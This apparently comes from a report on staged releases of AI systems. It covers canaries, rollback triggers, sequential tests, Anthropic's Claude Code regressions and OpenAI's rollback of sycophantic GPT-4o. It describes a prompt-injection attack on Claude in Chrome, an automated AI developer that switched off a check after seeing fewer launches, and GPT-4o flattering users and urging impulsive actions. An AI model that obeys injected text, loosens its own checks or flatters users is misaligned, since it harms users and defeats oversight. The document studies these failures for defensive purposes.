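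Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like the normal variation in feedback, and the company opened an investigation only towards the end of the month. It later gave several reasons for the delay. The evaluations were noisy, and they didn't show the decline because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to a routine change in load balancing.

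A fault that affects few requests is easy to miss in an average. As a rough calculation, suppose 10% of answers from the correct servers fail, and 30% of those from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, overall success falls by only 0.16 percentage points, and a comparison would need about 555,000 graded answers in each group to detect the drop. If the team compared the two kinds of server directly, about 60 answers from each would be enough. The team may therefore have enough data to find such a fault from the start, provided it breaks the results down by server.

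Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably, and added a test for unexpected characters. It replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly less efficient one. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service.

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes that new hardware and serving software go through the same offline check, shadow test and canary as a new model, and that the team keep checking a sample of requests after full release. This seems right, because users can't tell whether a bad answer comes from the model or from the machine that runs it. The checks after release probably matter most. A canary for the load-balancing change might well have looked fine, since the change did harm only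 in combination with an existing error.

### Limiting what an agent may do

A team can limit an agent's powers as well as its number of users, so that failures do less harm and affect fewer people. Lonkar lists several things a team can limit: the share of requests, users, tools, number of tool calls, kinds of data, running time and budget. Limiting the agent to a small share of traffic may be enough if it only reads and summarises. If it changes records, Lonkar suggests a shadow test or human approval of each action.

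*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after computer systems, sets out stages for giving an agent more autonomy. The agent first works on records of past incidents, then investigates live alerts without being able to change anything, and then takes actions under supervision. It gets limited freedom to act alone only after repeated good results in shadow tests and canaries. Its permissions expand only as it builds a record of using them well, however capable the underlying model is, and it returns to the shadow stage if its evidence or tools change materially.

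A company can also decide to keep a capable agent limited. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent for a company's data platform that could carry out whole workflows but still needs a person to approve its consequential actions. One such action is reprocessing old data, which can corrupt other systems if it goes wrong. The framework justifies the agent's level of freedom partly because its repairs are reversible, which is hard to reconcile with the risk of corrupting other systems.

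*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes limits that vary by user. Developers at the company first confirm every file edit and command, which slows the work, and switch to a more autonomous mode as their confidence grows. But confidence is a doubtful measure of safety, because Yu and colleagues found that people approve more of an agent's work as they do more reviews. Counting the actions that people refuse would give a team better evidence, since the agent would have taken roughly those actions without confirmation.

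Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, describes a trial that limited both who could use Claude and what it could do. The company gave 1,000 volunteers from its Max subscription plan a version of Claude that could click and type in their web browser. Users chose which sites it could visit, and it asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. The company blocked it from financial sites and some other categories of site. The main danger was prompt injection, for example an email with hidden text telling Claude to delete the user's messages. In 123 test cases, run in an experimental mode in which Claude asked for confirmation less often, these attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new protections and 11.2% with them.

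The programmer Simon Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it was wise to release such agents without completely reliable protection. By default, users had to approve risky actions, so the pilot was safer than that figure suggests. But attackers have little reason to target 1,000 people, so a pilot without incidents would be weak evidence that the agent is safe for millions.

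Anthropic relied heavily on new attack tests when it widened access to Claude in Chrome. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) reports that no attack in the original type of evaluation succeeded against Anthropic's newer models, so the company moved to harder attacks. With all protections on, none of these succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity cases. Claude can now act without asking because a separate classifier checks each action, though users can switch this off. The pilot was still useful for learning which sites people visit and what they ask for, which Anthropic had said internal testing couldn't reproduce.

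### Who takes the risk

A random sample of users gives the best evidence, because it resembles the people who will eventually get the candidate. But these users usually don't know they are in a canary and haven't agreed to it. The usual defence is that without a canary, everyone would get the new version at once, also without being asked. This is convincing for a routine update with no known faults, but weaker after a mixed result, when the team knowingly exposes some people to a weakness, partly to learn how much harm it does. Those users should at least know about the weakness and be able to switch back.

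Random selection is fairer if the team changes the hashing formula's seed for each canary, because otherwise the same people will be in every one. The team can also leave out accounts where a mistake would be especially harmful, such as hospitals. The canary then provides no evidence about those accounts, so they need a separate trial before full release. Zhao and colleagues give a similar warning about testing a feature in a couple of cities and then releasing it in all of them.

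Volunteers have agreed to the risk, but they differ from other users. For the Chrome pilot, Anthropic wanted people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose setups weren't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. This was considerate, but it excluded many of the people a failure would hurt most. Volunteers are probably also more skilled and patient than average. When the system is an agent, a volunteer can't consent on behalf of the colleagues whose emails are in the inbox. A company can, however, ask volunteers for permission to read their conversations, which would have helped the engineers in 2025.

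Staff are the easiest to ask and the quickest to report problems, although an employee may not feel free to refuse. But they know how the product is supposed to work, and they may not be using the same version as customers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a second series of problems, in March and April 2026, that staff did not catch. Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster, then reversed the change after users objected. A bug also made Claude forget its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Staff missed it partly because two unrelated experiments interfered with attempts to reproduce it. Engineers also told the model to keep its replies short, and found no regression in several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop.

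Outsiders noticed the decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which showed the agent reading less before it started editing. Anthropic then promised to have more staff use the exact public version and to gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality, leaving time to observe the effects.

For most updates it makes sense to start with staff, then add volunteers, then a small random share of users. Companies have also limited some of their strongest models to vetted organisations, mainly to keep them from attackers. When a team already knows of a serious fault, it should keep the update with people who have agreed to the risk until a fix or a limit removes that risk, even though the evidence will be less representative.

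## Watch conditions and rollback triggers set before launch

It is easier to decide before launch how bad a result must be to justify withdrawing the candidate, because nobody has good results to defend yet. A watch condition is a measure with a set limit that the team monitors during the release. If crossing the limit returns users to the current version, the condition is a rollback trigger.

### The parts of a trigger

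At Meta, every change to code or settings must pass automatic health checks while it rolls out. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a check as having three parts: a query that fetches a measure, a threshold for that measure, and a list of the rollout phases in which the check applies. The phases matter because a comparison that works on a whole region may be mostly noise on a tiny first canary. The threshold can also allow a certain share of readings to fall outside it and include a rule for missing data.

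A release with a known weakness needs a few more parts, including a person with authority to stop it and a date on which it ends. Take the company whose document assistant left out its sources on 9% of test questions, compared with 4% for the current version. Suppose the reviewer approved a 14-day release, with the current version still answering questions about pay and leave. Each day the candidate answers about 400 of the remaining questions, and a control group of the same size stays on the current version. The team could write two limits for missing sources:

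| Part | Pause | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of answers with no source, counted by a program | Same |
| Comparison group | The control, on the same days, without pay and leave questions | Same |
| Limit | 8 points above the control | 12 points above the control |
| Time window | All answers since the release began, checked each morning | Same |
| Minimum sample | 800 answers from each version | 400 answers from each version |
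| Action | Nobody new gets the candidate, and the team reads the failures | The current version takes back all questions |
| If the count is missing | Pause the same day | Reverse after two days |
| Who may stop it | The engineer on duty, without asking anyone | The software, or the engineer on duty |
| Who may restart it | The reviewer who approved the release | Same, as a new release |
| Expiry | Reversal after two working days without a decision | Day 14, unless the reviewer approves an extension |

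The tests predicted a gap of 5 points, so a limit of 5 would stop a candidate that behaves as expected about half the time. The limit has to be higher to allow for chance. With n answers from each version, the standard error of the gap is √((0.09 × 0.91 + 0.04 × 0.96)/n), which is 1.7 points for 400 answers and 1.2 for 800. If the true gap is 5 points, the 8-point limit will pause the release by mistake less than 1% of the time over the fortnight. If the true gap is 10, it will pause the release on the second morning about 92% of the time.

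The reversal needs fewer answers because its limit is further from the expected result. A candidate with a true gap of 5 points would reach the 12-point limit on the first morning in only a few releases out of 100,000, and one with a true gap of 15 points would reach it about 91% of the time.

The predicted gap is uncertain because it comes from 600 test questions. If the true gap is 7 points, which those tests don't rule out, the release has roughly a one-in-five chance of pausing on the second morning. That chance is acceptable for a pause, which takes the team a morning of reading, but too high for a reversal.

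If no minimum sample is required, a canary can pass without receiving any traffic. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a canary system for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, includes a test confirming that a canary with no traffic during its waiting period goes on to full release. That may suit a system where some abilities are rarely needed, but a release with a known fault should pause if it gets no traffic.

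Counting missing sources also isn't enough, because the answers that harm employees most are both wrong and unsourced. The program can't tell which answers are wrong, but a person can read all of the candidate's unsourced answers, about 36 a day, in a little over an hour. In the tests, three of 600 answers were wrong, unsourced and about something other than pay and leave, so the reviewer should expect about two a day. Seven or more would occur by chance on about one day in 220, so seven is a reasonable threshold for a pause.

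Some events call for action without a statistical test. If the candidate answers a question about pay, the limit on its use has failed, and the team should pause the release until it knows why. If the candidate shows one employee another's personal data, the software should reverse the release at once.

### Why the limits come first

Almost any result can look acceptable once the team has seen it. Someone who wants to launch can describe a 9-point gap as "only 4 more than we expected." The waivers before the Challenger accident were justified in much the same way. Writing down a limit and the reason for it in advance at least forces people to admit when they are overriding it. A limit chosen after seeing the data also has no known false alarm rate, because the team will tend to set it just beyond whatever has happened so far.

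Software can also loosen launch rules. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) follows an automated developer that kept revising how it analysed experiments. It turned on a correction for checking results repeatedly, then switched it off after a performance report showed far fewer launches. Versions that kept the daily checks without the correction exceeded their 5% error limit. The developer could see the launch count and change the rule that limited launches. Teams should avoid this arrangement whether the developer is a person or a program.

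Teams can test rollback limits before launch instead of guessing them. At Meta, engineers can replay a proposed check against minute-by-minute data from the past 30 days to see which real incidents it would have caught and how often it would have raised a false alarm. Datadog's *Set Up Preconfigured Deployment Gates*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring product, recommends running new rules for a week or two in a mode that records their results without acting on them. A team with neither tool can split the current version's users into two groups and compare them. Any alarm is false because both groups have the same version.

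Limits also go out of date. KL and colleagues found that a well-tuned check gradually stopped measuring what its author intended because the service around it changed every day. The team should review its limits between releases. If the team discovers during a canary that a limit is wrong, it can tighten the limit immediately, but loosening it should need the same approval as the release.

Lonkar suggests sorting changes into risk tiers before testing them. Rewording a prompt might be low risk, changing how an agent uses its memory might be medium risk, and giving it access to sensitive data or outside actions might be high risk. The tier determines the size and length of the canary, who has to approve it and who can reverse it. Sorting first prevents a team from deciding that a change was low-risk because its results were good.

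### Automatic action or a person

When the canary's error rate is too far from the control's, Google recommends pausing and rolling back, or perhaps contacting a person to help. At Meta, most systems roll back automatically, while some pause and alert the engineer on call. The choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be real, how much harm users suffer while a person gets to it, and what an unnecessary reversal costs. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm during the wait and F the cost of a needless reversal, automatic action is better when

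p × H > (1 − p) × F

For leaked personal data, H is so large that automatic reversal makes sense even if nine alarms in ten are false. For missing citations, H is small, particularly at three in the morning when few people are asking questions, so a person can decide at nine. The 12-point reversal in the example can still be automatic, because p is close to 1 when the result is that far from what was expected.

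False alarms interrupt rollouts and make engineers less likely to trust later alarms. Suppose one candidate in ten is bad, and a trigger stops 90% of the bad candidates and 5% of the good ones. Out of 100 canaries, it will stop nine bad candidates and four or five good ones, so about a third of its alarms will be false. If careless checking causes it to stop 19% of the good candidates, about two-thirds of its alarms will be false, and engineers will reasonably start to assume that the next one is too.

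KL and colleagues consider a check that often raises false alarms to be worse than no check. At Meta, false alarms also delayed other queued releases and tired the engineers on call. Over a year, Meta cut its company-wide false-alarm rate from 12.1% to 2.7% by measuring, replaying and repairing checks. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 random failures and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low. A team could reach a low rate just by loosening its limits, so KL and colleagues also estimate how many real regressions each check catches.

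Meta is also extending its system to report how badly and how widely a change breached a limit, so that a small breach on a few machines and a tenfold breach across a region can lead to different responses. The two limits for the document assistant are a simple version of this.

Evaluations of updating policies should also count the cost of asking a person, because otherwise a policy could look prudent by escalating everything. In their study of these policies, Sadeghian and colleagues set the cost of each alert at a twentieth of the cost of retraining a model, and the cost of each rollback at a fifth.

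The right response also depends on the cause. Google points out that bad canary results may not be caused by the canary. Sadeghian and colleagues separate two kinds of rollback. After one caused by corrupted input data, their system doesn't retrain until the data recover or a long time limit runs out. After one caused by a poor model, it can retrain sooner if the restored model deteriorates badly. In a test designed after the main results, this distinction let updating resume where a single fixed waiting period did not. In the main test with corrupted data, though, the system still did worse than policies that kept retraining. If the document assistant fails because its document index is broken, the team should wait until the index is repaired, since a week's delay alone would not help.

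### The cost of looking often

Checking repeatedly raises the false-alarm rate of a standard 5% test to about 14% after five evenly spaced checks and 19% after ten. The rate after ten checks is lower than the 40% for ten separate tests on fresh data because each check includes the data from earlier ones.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% evenly among the looks. With ten looks, the team can require significance at the 0.5% level each time, which keeps the total false-positive rate at or below 5%. This is stricter than necessary because the looks share data. A level of about 1.1% at each of ten evenly spaced looks would keep the total at 5%.

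The allowed false-positive rate can also be split unequally across looks. After switching off its correction, the automated developer in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* wrote a rule that required a p-value below 0.0004 on each of days 4 to 13, and below 0.0414 on day 14. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the versions are the same.) The ten early looks add at most 0.4% to the chance of a false positive and the last adds at most 4.14%, for a total of at most 4.54%. A difference has to be about 3.5 standard errors to count on the early days and about 2.04 on the last day, slightly more than the 1.96 that a single test requires.

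In a canary, a rule like this would stop only a very bad candidate early, and would keep almost all of its ability to detect a smaller fault at the end. It seems a good default for services that check results once a day.

A confidence sequence lets the team look at the data whenever it likes, whereas the budget method requires it to plan its looks. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only at one moment that the team chose beforehand. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each amount of data, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The team can therefore stop as soon as an interval for the difference between two versions excludes zero, and the chance of ever doing this by mistake is at most 5%.

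The drawback of sequential methods is wider intervals. With the formulas that Lindon and colleagues give for estimating a whole distribution, the sequential band is about twice as wide as the ordinary one, whether there are 100 observations or 10,000. Halving the band's width takes about four times as much data.

### Netflix's results

The single-use tests that Netflix's developers kept rerunning were part of Kayenta, the company's canary-testing software. To measure the effect of rerunning them, Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries in which both versions were identical and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 from each version. The ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, and the sequential test raised none.

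They also report two real canaries. In one, a new version of the Netflix app made viewers wait longer for a film to start. The sequential test detected the slowdown after about 65 seconds, when the increase in the median delay could only be estimated as between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the other, a bug stopped playback on some devices, and the test detected the drop in playback starts in 11 seconds. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

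The speed depends on Netflix's traffic, since thousands of people press play every minute. A document assistant that gives 400 answers a day can't detect a problem in 11 seconds. For such a service, the useful results are the 57 and 64 false alarms, which show the risk of checking a dashboard all day and stopping at the first bad number.

Lindon and colleagues also give a rule for ending a canary that goes well. The team chooses a difference too small to matter, and the test stops once it can exclude anything larger. Without this rule, a sequential test of two equally good versions would usually run forever. The rule also limits how many observations the canary can need, which helps with planning.

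Other methods make the tests faster or adapt them to different kinds of data. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shortened a streaming canary by adjusting for each device's performance before the test. An AI company could do something similar with each user's earlier rate of complaints. Lindon and Malek extended sequential tests to counts, such as the number of errors from each version. In *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, Schultzberg and Ankargren, two data scientists at Spotify, treat whether data arrive in batches or as a continuous stream as one of the main considerations in choosing a method.

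Some failures take time to appear. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, study crashes caused by programs that gradually use up a device's memory, which may happen within minutes on one device and after hours on another. At each moment, their method estimates how many devices would have crashed by then if every device in the test had the new version, and how many if every device had the old one. In a real canary with devices split evenly between the two versions, the method detected an increase in crashes almost immediately.

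Early results can also mislead when AI agents work on long tasks. A candidate that works faster than the current version will finish more tasks on the first day, so it may show more failures as well as more successes, even if it fails less often. In one simulation by Lindon and Kallus, the new version looked better early because its results came sooner, and the old version overtook it later. They therefore use early results only to describe what has happened so far, not to name a winner. A cruder remedy is to count only tasks that began long enough ago to have finished, but this delays every alarm by that length of time.

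### Kayenta's marginal score and Argo's inconclusive result

Two widely available tools have a result between pass and fail. One is Kayenta, part of Spinnaker, which is open-source software for releasing new versions of programs. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, Kayenta compares each measure between the canary and a baseline, and fails the measure only if a statistical test finds the canary clearly worse. The score for a group of measures is the percentage that passed, and the overall score is a weighted average of the group scores.

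Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests 75 and 95 as starting values for the two thresholds. The canary fails immediately if any run scores below 75, and succeeds if the final run scores 95 or more. A score in between is marginal. The canary continues after a marginal run, but fails if the final run is marginal. Armory's *Use Automatic Canary Analysis in Spinnaker*, a guide from a company that sells a version of Spinnaker, describes a slightly stricter rule, in which a single marginal run makes the canary fail at the end. According to the guide, the canary is allowed to finish so that somebody can look at the marginal results and decide whether to go ahead anyway.

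If a team groups citation rate with 19 other measures and only citation rate fails, the score is 95 and the canary passes. Spinnaker therefore recommends giving an important measure its own group or marking it as critical. A large enough failure in a critical measure sets the whole score to zero, so the measure acts as a hard gate on live traffic.

The suggested three hours are also far too short for most AI measures. Kayenta needs at least 50 readings of each measure per run, but 50 one-minute readings from the document assistant's canary would include only about 14 answers.

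Argo Rollouts releases software on Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines. According to Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery*, a rollout continues if its analysis succeeds, aborts if it fails and pauses if it is inconclusive. A team can allow for inconclusive results by setting separate conditions for success and failure with a gap between them. For the document assistant, a difference in missing sources of less than 8 points would be a success, 12 or more would be a failure, and anything between would pause the rollout until a person resumes or aborts it.

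Argo's pause suits a conditional release better than Kayenta's marginal score because it stops the rollout from growing and requires a decision. Unlike a hold before launch, though, a pause leaves the canary users on the candidate. If nobody acted on the pause, those users would stay on the candidate indefinitely, so the example rolls the release back after two working days.

Argo can also be set to abort only after several bad readings. In one of its examples, it checks every five minutes whether at least 95% of requests succeed, and aborts after three readings below that. This avoids reacting to a single bad reading, but three readings take at least ten minutes, and in the same example the canary grows by 20% of traffic every ten minutes. A severe fault should therefore trigger an abort after one reading.

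The default treatment of missing data is lenient. Kayenta normally ignores a measure that has no data, and if a whole group has none, the group scores 100. The canary fails automatically only if at least half of all its measures are missing. A broken citation counter would therefore not count against the canary unless the team has marked that measure as requiring data. In Argo Rollouts, a team can set a time for automatic promotion, and if a check before the switch to the new version is still running at that time, the software marks the check successful. A sample script from Datadog treats the release as approved if Datadog's own service stays unavailable after several attempts. This is often sensible for ordinary software because it keeps an outage from blocking every release, but a team that has promised to watch a known weakness should change all three settings.

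### The record of a canary

Lonkar requires an explicit stop condition, an explicit authority to stop, and criteria that the team fixes before the canary begins. If the team checks the results repeatedly, it has to use either a sequential method or a plain operational limit, such as a maximum number of policy violations. Lonkar also lists what a useful record contains:

- the hash of the candidate and of the current version (a hash is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anything in the file changes)
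- the start and end times
- how much traffic the candidate received
- the value of each measure
- any alerts
- the reason for a rollback
- any compensating actions, such as cancelling an order the agent placed by mistake

The list doesn't include the limits or the name of the person who could stop the canary. The record should include both, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the team followed its own rules.

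The hashes help enforce Lonkar's rule that a candidate may not change itself during the canary, since a rewritten prompt would no longer match its hash. Each new version has to start as a new candidate, unless the team has a separate, justified method for systems that learn while in use.

The rule is harder to follow than it looks, since many agents store notes about their work and read them later. An agent can behave differently on the tenth day even if nobody has edited it. A strict team could freeze the agent's memory during the canary, but then it would miss faults that build up with use. It seems more practical to let the agent add notes about its tasks, forbid it to change its instructions, tools or permissions, and save a copy of its memory each day. If something went wrong, the team would then at least know which notes the agent had at the time.

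### Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic published the dates and reasons for the three changes that lowered Claude Code's quality in March and April 2026, so we can ask what a written rollback trigger would have done.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort for Opus 4.6 from high to medium. High effort used up users' allowances quickly, and some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks with much less waiting. Anthropic accepted that trade-off and explained the change in a message inside the program.

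Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. In response, Anthropic added startup notices and a selector to make the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, after 34 days, the company restored the higher default and called lowering it "the wrong tradeoff".

The caching fault began on 26 March. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to discard the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it discarded the reasoning again at every later step of that session, so Claude seemed forgetful. Each request also had to process text that would normally have come from a cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some users ran out of their allowance early.

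The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. When Anthropic later ran its automatic reviewer on the faulty code with enough of the surrounding code, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

The brevity instruction came on 16 April with Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. It limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Engineers found the resulting 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

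The changes overlapped and affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

A written trigger would probably have helped most with reasoning effort, because the loss was known. A two-week expiry would have restored high effort on 18 March, 20 days before the actual reversal, unless somebody had produced evidence for keeping the change. In its account, Anthropic does not mention keeping any users on high effort for comparison, which would have been the best source of that evidence.

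But the choice of measure would have mattered. If the trigger had been the share of users who switched back to high, it would not have fired, since most people kept the new default. KL and colleagues found the same habit at Meta, where most engineers never changed their default health check. Keeping a default is weak evidence that someone likes it. A better measure would have been blind grading of finished tasks from both groups, or complaints about quality per thousand sessions.

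A trigger could also have caught the caching fault if it had tested the promised benefit. The change was supposed to make resumed sessions cheaper and faster, so a limit on their cost relative to the control would probably have revealed within a day or two that many had become more expensive. The team would have had to separately examine sessions that had been idle for an hour, because the fault affected only those. Many watch conditions cover only what might get worse, but one for the expected gain is also useful, and the team has usually measured that gain already.

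A live trigger would have done little to detect the harm from the brevity instruction. If success had fallen from 90% to 87%, detecting the drop would have taken about 1,800 graded sessions from each group. Claude Code has plenty of sessions, but grading them well is slow, and the change lasted only four days. The wider offline tests found the loss with less work and could have done so before release.

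Setting a trigger would also have forced Anthropic to state the purpose of each change. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that the company had discarded old reasoning to save money and that speed was "a convenient excuse". Another thought it deceptive to change a product's instructions without notice after publishing test scores obtained with the old ones. A dated record of the expected gain and the accepted loss wouldn't have satisfied everyone, but it would have been better evidence than an explanation written afterwards.

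Besides gradual rollouts with time for observation, Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to keep measuring the effect of individual lines, and to restrict changes meant for one model to that model. These measures address the weaknesses that the three cases revealed, but the published list includes no expiry dates and no limits at which the company would withdraw a change. Anthropic already knew in March that users were unhappy, and a longer observation period alone would not have made clear when to stop.

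### Change control plans for medical devices

US medical device regulation has a formal version of conditions written in advance. A device maker normally has to go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This suits software poorly, particularly AI models that improve with new data. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

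In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks companies to describe the specific changes they intend to make and how they will develop, test and release each one, including the results it must achieve. Companies should also assess the benefits and risks of the changes and explain how they will control the risks. If a change doesn't meet the stated criteria, the company shouldn't release it.

The plan's main advantage over a private trigger is that the company can't quietly change its limit, because another organisation has agreed to it and holds a copy. But the plan mostly controls which updates may be released, so a company still needs its own triggers for withdrawing an update that passed its tests and then performed badly in use.

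The approach works best for changes that a company can describe beforehand, such as retraining a model that reads X-rays on images from a new type of scanner. It would be much harder to use for a general assistant, where replacing the underlying model can change almost every behaviour at once. An AI company could still borrow the main idea by giving its limits to someone outside the product team before each release and letting only that person change them.

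## Rolling back, and what it cannot undo

A rollback trigger only helps if the team can return users to a version that still works. For a simple program, this may just mean reinstalling the last release. An AI system has several parts that change at different times, so the team needs to know which version of each part the previous release used.

### What to restore together

Lonkar suggests preparing a recovery package. It may contain the earlier configuration, the versions of the agent's tools, feature flags (switches that turn functions on or off), the routing settings that control where each request goes, and the steps for converting saved memory back to its old format. Most products also need the previous model, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), safety filters and the software that runs the model.

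A team that rolls back only one part of a system may create an untested combination. Suppose an update changes the model, system prompt, tools, memory format, routing and safety filters. Six parts with two versions each make 64 combinations, and the team has probably tested only the all-old and all-new ones. An older model may misread notes that the newer one saved in a different format, and an older filter may not check a tool that engineers added later. A new prompt may also work badly with an older model. Anthropic's brevity instruction hurt Opus 4.6 as well as Opus 4.7, so restoring the older model but keeping the new prompt would not have solved the problem.

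The team also has to restore the part that is at fault, which may not be the model. The day after GPT-5's launch in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "autoswitcher", which chose a model for each request, had been broken for much of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Replacing the model would not have repaired the switch. During Anthropic's output corruption later that month, Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours. According to a notice that Willison quotes, the company rolled back the software that runs the model.

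It seems safest to store all the parts of a version as one numbered bundle and switch the whole bundle at once. Even then, the old version may behave differently when restored, because the documents it searches and the outside services it calls may have changed. Before switching back, the team can run the old version on a short test set and compare the results with its recorded scores.

### OpenAI's reversal by the clock

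OpenAI published a timetable for the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout begins |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Next two days | Staff monitor early use and feedback |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude that the model is not behaving as expected |
| Late Sunday night | OpenAI changes the system prompt as a stopgap |
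| Monday 28 April | The full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI could change the system prompt quickly because the prompt is text sent with each request, and changing it doesn't change the model. The company credits the new prompt with reducing much of the harm. But the stopgap was also a new combination of model and prompt, and a prompt can't reliably remove a habit that comes from training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman (2025) that a model instructed not to flatter people might learn to avoid only obvious flattery.

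OpenAI says the rollback took 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. It doesn't describe the steps, but presumably many machines had to load the old model and take over traffic gradually. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and the old version could fail too if it suddenly received all their requests. A company can shorten a rollback by keeping the old version running on some machines after a full release, but those machines then can't do other work.

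The update combined changes to how feedback was used with work on memory and fresher data, and OpenAI withdrew all of it, so users presumably lost some improvements as well. Smaller releases would have let the company keep more of that work, but it suspected that the changes did harm only in combination, and separate tests would have missed such an effect.

### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback affects only what the system does next. If an agent has sent an email, deleted a file or paid an invoice, restoring its old prompt reverses none of this. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes:

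| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a database | Act alone |
| Restorable | Saving a change in a project's version history | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Closing a browser tab that may hold unsaved text | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act alone |

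The researchers applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, their draft ratings classed 115, or 57%, as irreversible. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI help, only half matched, and nearly all the disagreements were toward greater severity. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider would see a notification, so the true share is uncertain.

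Undoing an action can also do damage. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time, while merging the versions removed only the agent's edit. In another test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. An undo command in a version-control system removed a colleague's newer change and left the agent's in place. The researchers chose these cases to expose such problems, so the results don't show how common they are.

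Advice is harder to trace than an agent's actions. OpenAI said the April update could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. If somebody resigned that weekend with ChatGPT's encouragement, Monday's rollback came too late to prevent it. OpenAI does not mention, in either of its accounts, contacting people who received such advice. Finding them would have meant searching very personal conversations, but a company could at least post a notice inside the product.

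Memories saved by a faulty version can carry its errors into the restored one. OpenAI found that users' saved memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. A flattering model might save a note that a user's business plan is brilliant, and the older model would later treat that note as fact. Deleting everything saved since the release would also remove accurate notes, such as a user's new address. If each note is labeled with the version that wrote it, the team can review the ones from the withdrawn version.

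Research offers little guidance on rolling back AI agents with lasting memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of these agents, covers 435 works and included a specific search for rollback. Only 27 works included any rollback mechanism, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, it can't roll them back, because anyone may have kept a copy. The whole conditional release therefore has to happen before publication. For this reason, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers of the most capable models to offer controlled access first, and to publish weights only after a sufficient period without substantial harm.

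### Compensating actions and transaction limits

A compensating action makes up for an effect that the team can't erase, for example by refunding a payment or sending a correction. Database engineers have long used a pattern called a saga, which splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

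Several projects have adapted sagas to AI agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it constructs the workflow. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) avoids using a language model to plan the recovery, because that is expensive and the model may make things up. Instead, developers define how to undo each action, and the software uses a log of the agent's work to undo the actions, starting with the latest.

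Suppose an agent books a hotel room, pays the deposit and emails the guest. Undoing this would take a cancellation, a refund and a correction to the guest, who may already have bought a train ticket. It is better to check the booking first and send the email last. *Cordon* (2026) builds this kind of delay into the software. Changes to local files stay reversible within a transaction, while messages and other outside effects can wait until the system has checked them.

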